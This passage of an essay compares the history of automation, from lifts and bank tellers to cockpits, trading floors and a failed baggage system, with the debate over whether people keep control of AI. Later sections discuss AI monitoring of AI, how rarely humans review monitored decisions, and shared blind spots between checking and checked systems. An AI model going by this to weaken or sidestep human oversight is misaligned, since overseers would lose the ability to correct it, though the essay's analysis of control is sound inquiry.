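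The pandemic also tested whether floor traders still mattered. The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 and carried on electronically. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch compared shares that had floor traders with similar shares on exchanges that had none. If trading costs rose from 10 to 14 for the first group and from 10 to 13 for the second, the pandemic would presumably account for the shared rise of 3, and closing the floor for the remaining 1. Using this method, they found that the closure raised trading costs, made prices more volatile and moved them further from the shares' apparent value.

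The comparison assumes that the pandemic would otherwise have affected both groups equally. That is uncertain because the companies listed in New York include more banks and oil producers, and markets hit bottom and central banks intervened that week. Still, the study found a use for people in a market where machines do nearly all the trading. The exchange began reopening the floor on 26 May. The traders had been away for only two months, and the floor had kept its rules and equipment, so their return doesn't show whether people could again handle a whole day's trading, which they almost certainly could not do at today's volumes.

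### What the people on the job kept, and what others kept

| Case | Did the machine stay? | Did the jobs stay? | Could people do the work again? | Who has the last word? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifts | Yes | Hardly any | Yes, easily | Passengers choose the floor; owners and inspectors set the rules |
| Bank tellers | Yes | Until about 2010, then many went | Yes, if banks reopened branches | Bank managers, within the law |
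| Cockpits | Yes | Two of five | Partly; pilots still practise, navigators are gone | The captain, within limits that designers and regulators set |
| Stock exchanges | Yes | A small part | Not at present volumes | Exchanges and regulators; programs between interventions |

In all four cases the machines stayed, and people kept some form of final control. But the people who lost the work rarely got that control. Lift operators did not become lift inspectors, and displaced telephone operators had much the same experience. Navigators did not become regulators. Some floor traders did learn to run trading programs, and pilots became supervisors of their autopilots, though such work can leave them out of practice. A claim that "people" moved into supervision can therefore be true of a society even when almost nobody who had done the job made that move.

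Supervisors also varied in how much authority they had. An inspector who closes an unsafe lift and a regulator who grounds an aircraft can both enforce their decisions. The pilots on the first 737 MAX flight were expected to supervise without the information they needed. On exchanges, people have authority over the rules but little control over any particular second of trading. People generally kept the most control where they could pause the machine without serious harm, test it separately, and force its owner to change it. Of these examples, a lift meets those conditions best, followed by a stock market and then an aircraft in flight.

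### Machines that people gave up

These four cases exaggerate both how permanent automation is and how well people control it, because historians rarely study machines that people abandoned after a few years. Suppose that companies introduce 100 machines and give up 60 of them within a decade. A historian who later studies famous machines will choose from the other 40 and may conclude that automation is never reversed. The historian may also overestimate how well people stay in control, because people may have banned or scrapped the machines they couldn't control.

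Denver's airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late, largely because the carts in its automated baggage system kept jamming and damaging bags. United Airlines used a reduced version of the system for ten years. In 2005, it went back to having workers drive the bags around in ordinary carts, which it expected to save about $1 million a month in maintenance.

By the ratchet test, this was a full reversal after a decade. It was easier because United could copy the other airlines at Denver, which had used people and ordinary carts all along, a few hundred metres away. Driving a baggage cart is also easy to learn, so we can infer little from United's return about loan officers who have judged no loans for ten years.

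The second example, Sedasys, failed much earlier. Johnson & Johnson developed the machine to sedate patients during procedures such as colonoscopies without needing an anaesthetist present. Anaesthetists objected, and in 2013 the American regulator approved it only for limited use. The company stopped selling it in 2016 because too few hospitals had bought it. Anaesthetists had kept their skill and their influence over how hospitals did the work. People whom a hospital still needs for difficult operations may resist a machine more effectively than people it could dismiss altogether.

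### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a fairly hopeful conclusion by comparing AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and workflows around them, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes can kill people.

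Factory machines took over much of the physical labour, and workers moved to running and monitoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will likewise consist of controlling AI, which includes deciding what it should do and checking that it does it. They think a supervisor needn't be more capable than the system, because she can limit its access, test it, and install safeguards that work without her, as engineers did with lifts and exchanges did with trading programs. They also expect firms to want this control, because unreliable AI is bad for business.

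The history of lifts supports this account of adoption quite well. Driverless lifts existed by 1900, but large buildings could not use them until they had better levelling, automatic doors and willing passengers. Banks and exchanges are less reassuring about the speed of change. Tellers had decades to adjust to cash machines, while the New York Stock Exchange lost more than two-thirds of its share of trading in under five years. Its customers could send an order elsewhere by changing a line in a program, and much office work now passes through software in the same way.

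Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines left people in charge but give a different reason. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to understand what to calculate. Each machine took over a narrow task, and employers, armies and governments still needed people for nearly everything else. Even cruel regimes needed human workers and soldiers, so those people kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic needs tended to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues add that we easily overlook the protection this need for people provides, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

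The New York lift strike is a small example of this mechanism. In 1945 the operators' demands mattered to a governor because buildings needed the operators. Once machines had replaced them, a strike would hardly have delayed anyone. Lifts still serve the public because tenants can rent elsewhere, voters can demand inspections, and both groups earn money from other work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens if machines take over most of that other work too. The four cases don't show what would happen then, because each machine displaced one group while the economy still needed almost everybody else.

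Jedlička, who criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out conflict, uses historical comparisons mainly to help find patterns and doesn't claim that AI will repeat any of them. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. The image fits building owners, who could have replaced elevator operators decades before they did. It also fits United, which adopted an automated baggage system in Denver and later abandoned it. But it assumes that people can refuse a technology without losing everything to a rival who adopts it, and that they can still judge what adopting it would lead to.

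### Can machines supervise machines?

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether supervising AI remains work that only people can do well. If it does, more AI will mean more demand for supervisors, and employers and states will go on needing people. If machines can supervise too, people's move into controlling AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, may be temporary, as the extra teller jobs in the new branches were.

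But "supervising" covers several kinds of work. Software has long been able to look for faults that people have defined, as in the five-second pause in 2010. It is harder to judge whether the rule itself is good, as regulators did when they extended the limits to single shares. The right to change the rule is a matter of authority, which a machine does not gain through skill alone. A program might judge lending rules better than the bank's board while the board still decides which rules to adopt. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such a right gives people little control if those who could ignore them no longer need them.

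Some evidence from 2026 favours the view that machines can take over routine checking. Anthropic's programming agent now relies by default on an automated check instead of the user's approval. Inside the company, people review only about one case for every five million decisions that the monitoring software analyses. Engineers also supervise agents in other ways, such as by giving them instructions or testing the finished program, so the ratio doesn't measure all human control. But it gives little sign of a large new class of jobs for people who check AI.

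The evidence on harder judgements is more mixed. By Anthropic's own figures, its best model now beats people more often than not at choosing the next step in research, yet all of the company's AI research still involves people. AI research is also already done on computers, and programs can test many of its results, which is much less true of the work in a hospital or a court.

People also kept the power to stop. OpenAI's managers decided to pause training in September, though their later decision to resume relied partly on information from AI agents that had searched for flaws. An aviation regulator can test a repaired 737 with its own pilots, but a company that needs similar AI to find the faults in its own has a weaker check, because both systems may miss the same fault.

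Narayanan and Kapoor themselves limit the comparison with electricity. In late 2025 they wrote a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely fast. Both sides agreed that AI able to do practically everything people do would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They disagree about whether that will happen, and the history of lifts can't show which side is right.

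Employment figures could help test these two views. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, firms that use ten times as much AI should employ more people to direct and check it, and those people should be able to change what it does. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the number of supervisors should rise at first and then fall as the AI does more of the work. A count taken too early could mislead, as the history of bank tellers shows. In 2002, 17 years of data showed that the numbers of machines and tellers had both grown, but the number of tellers later fell.
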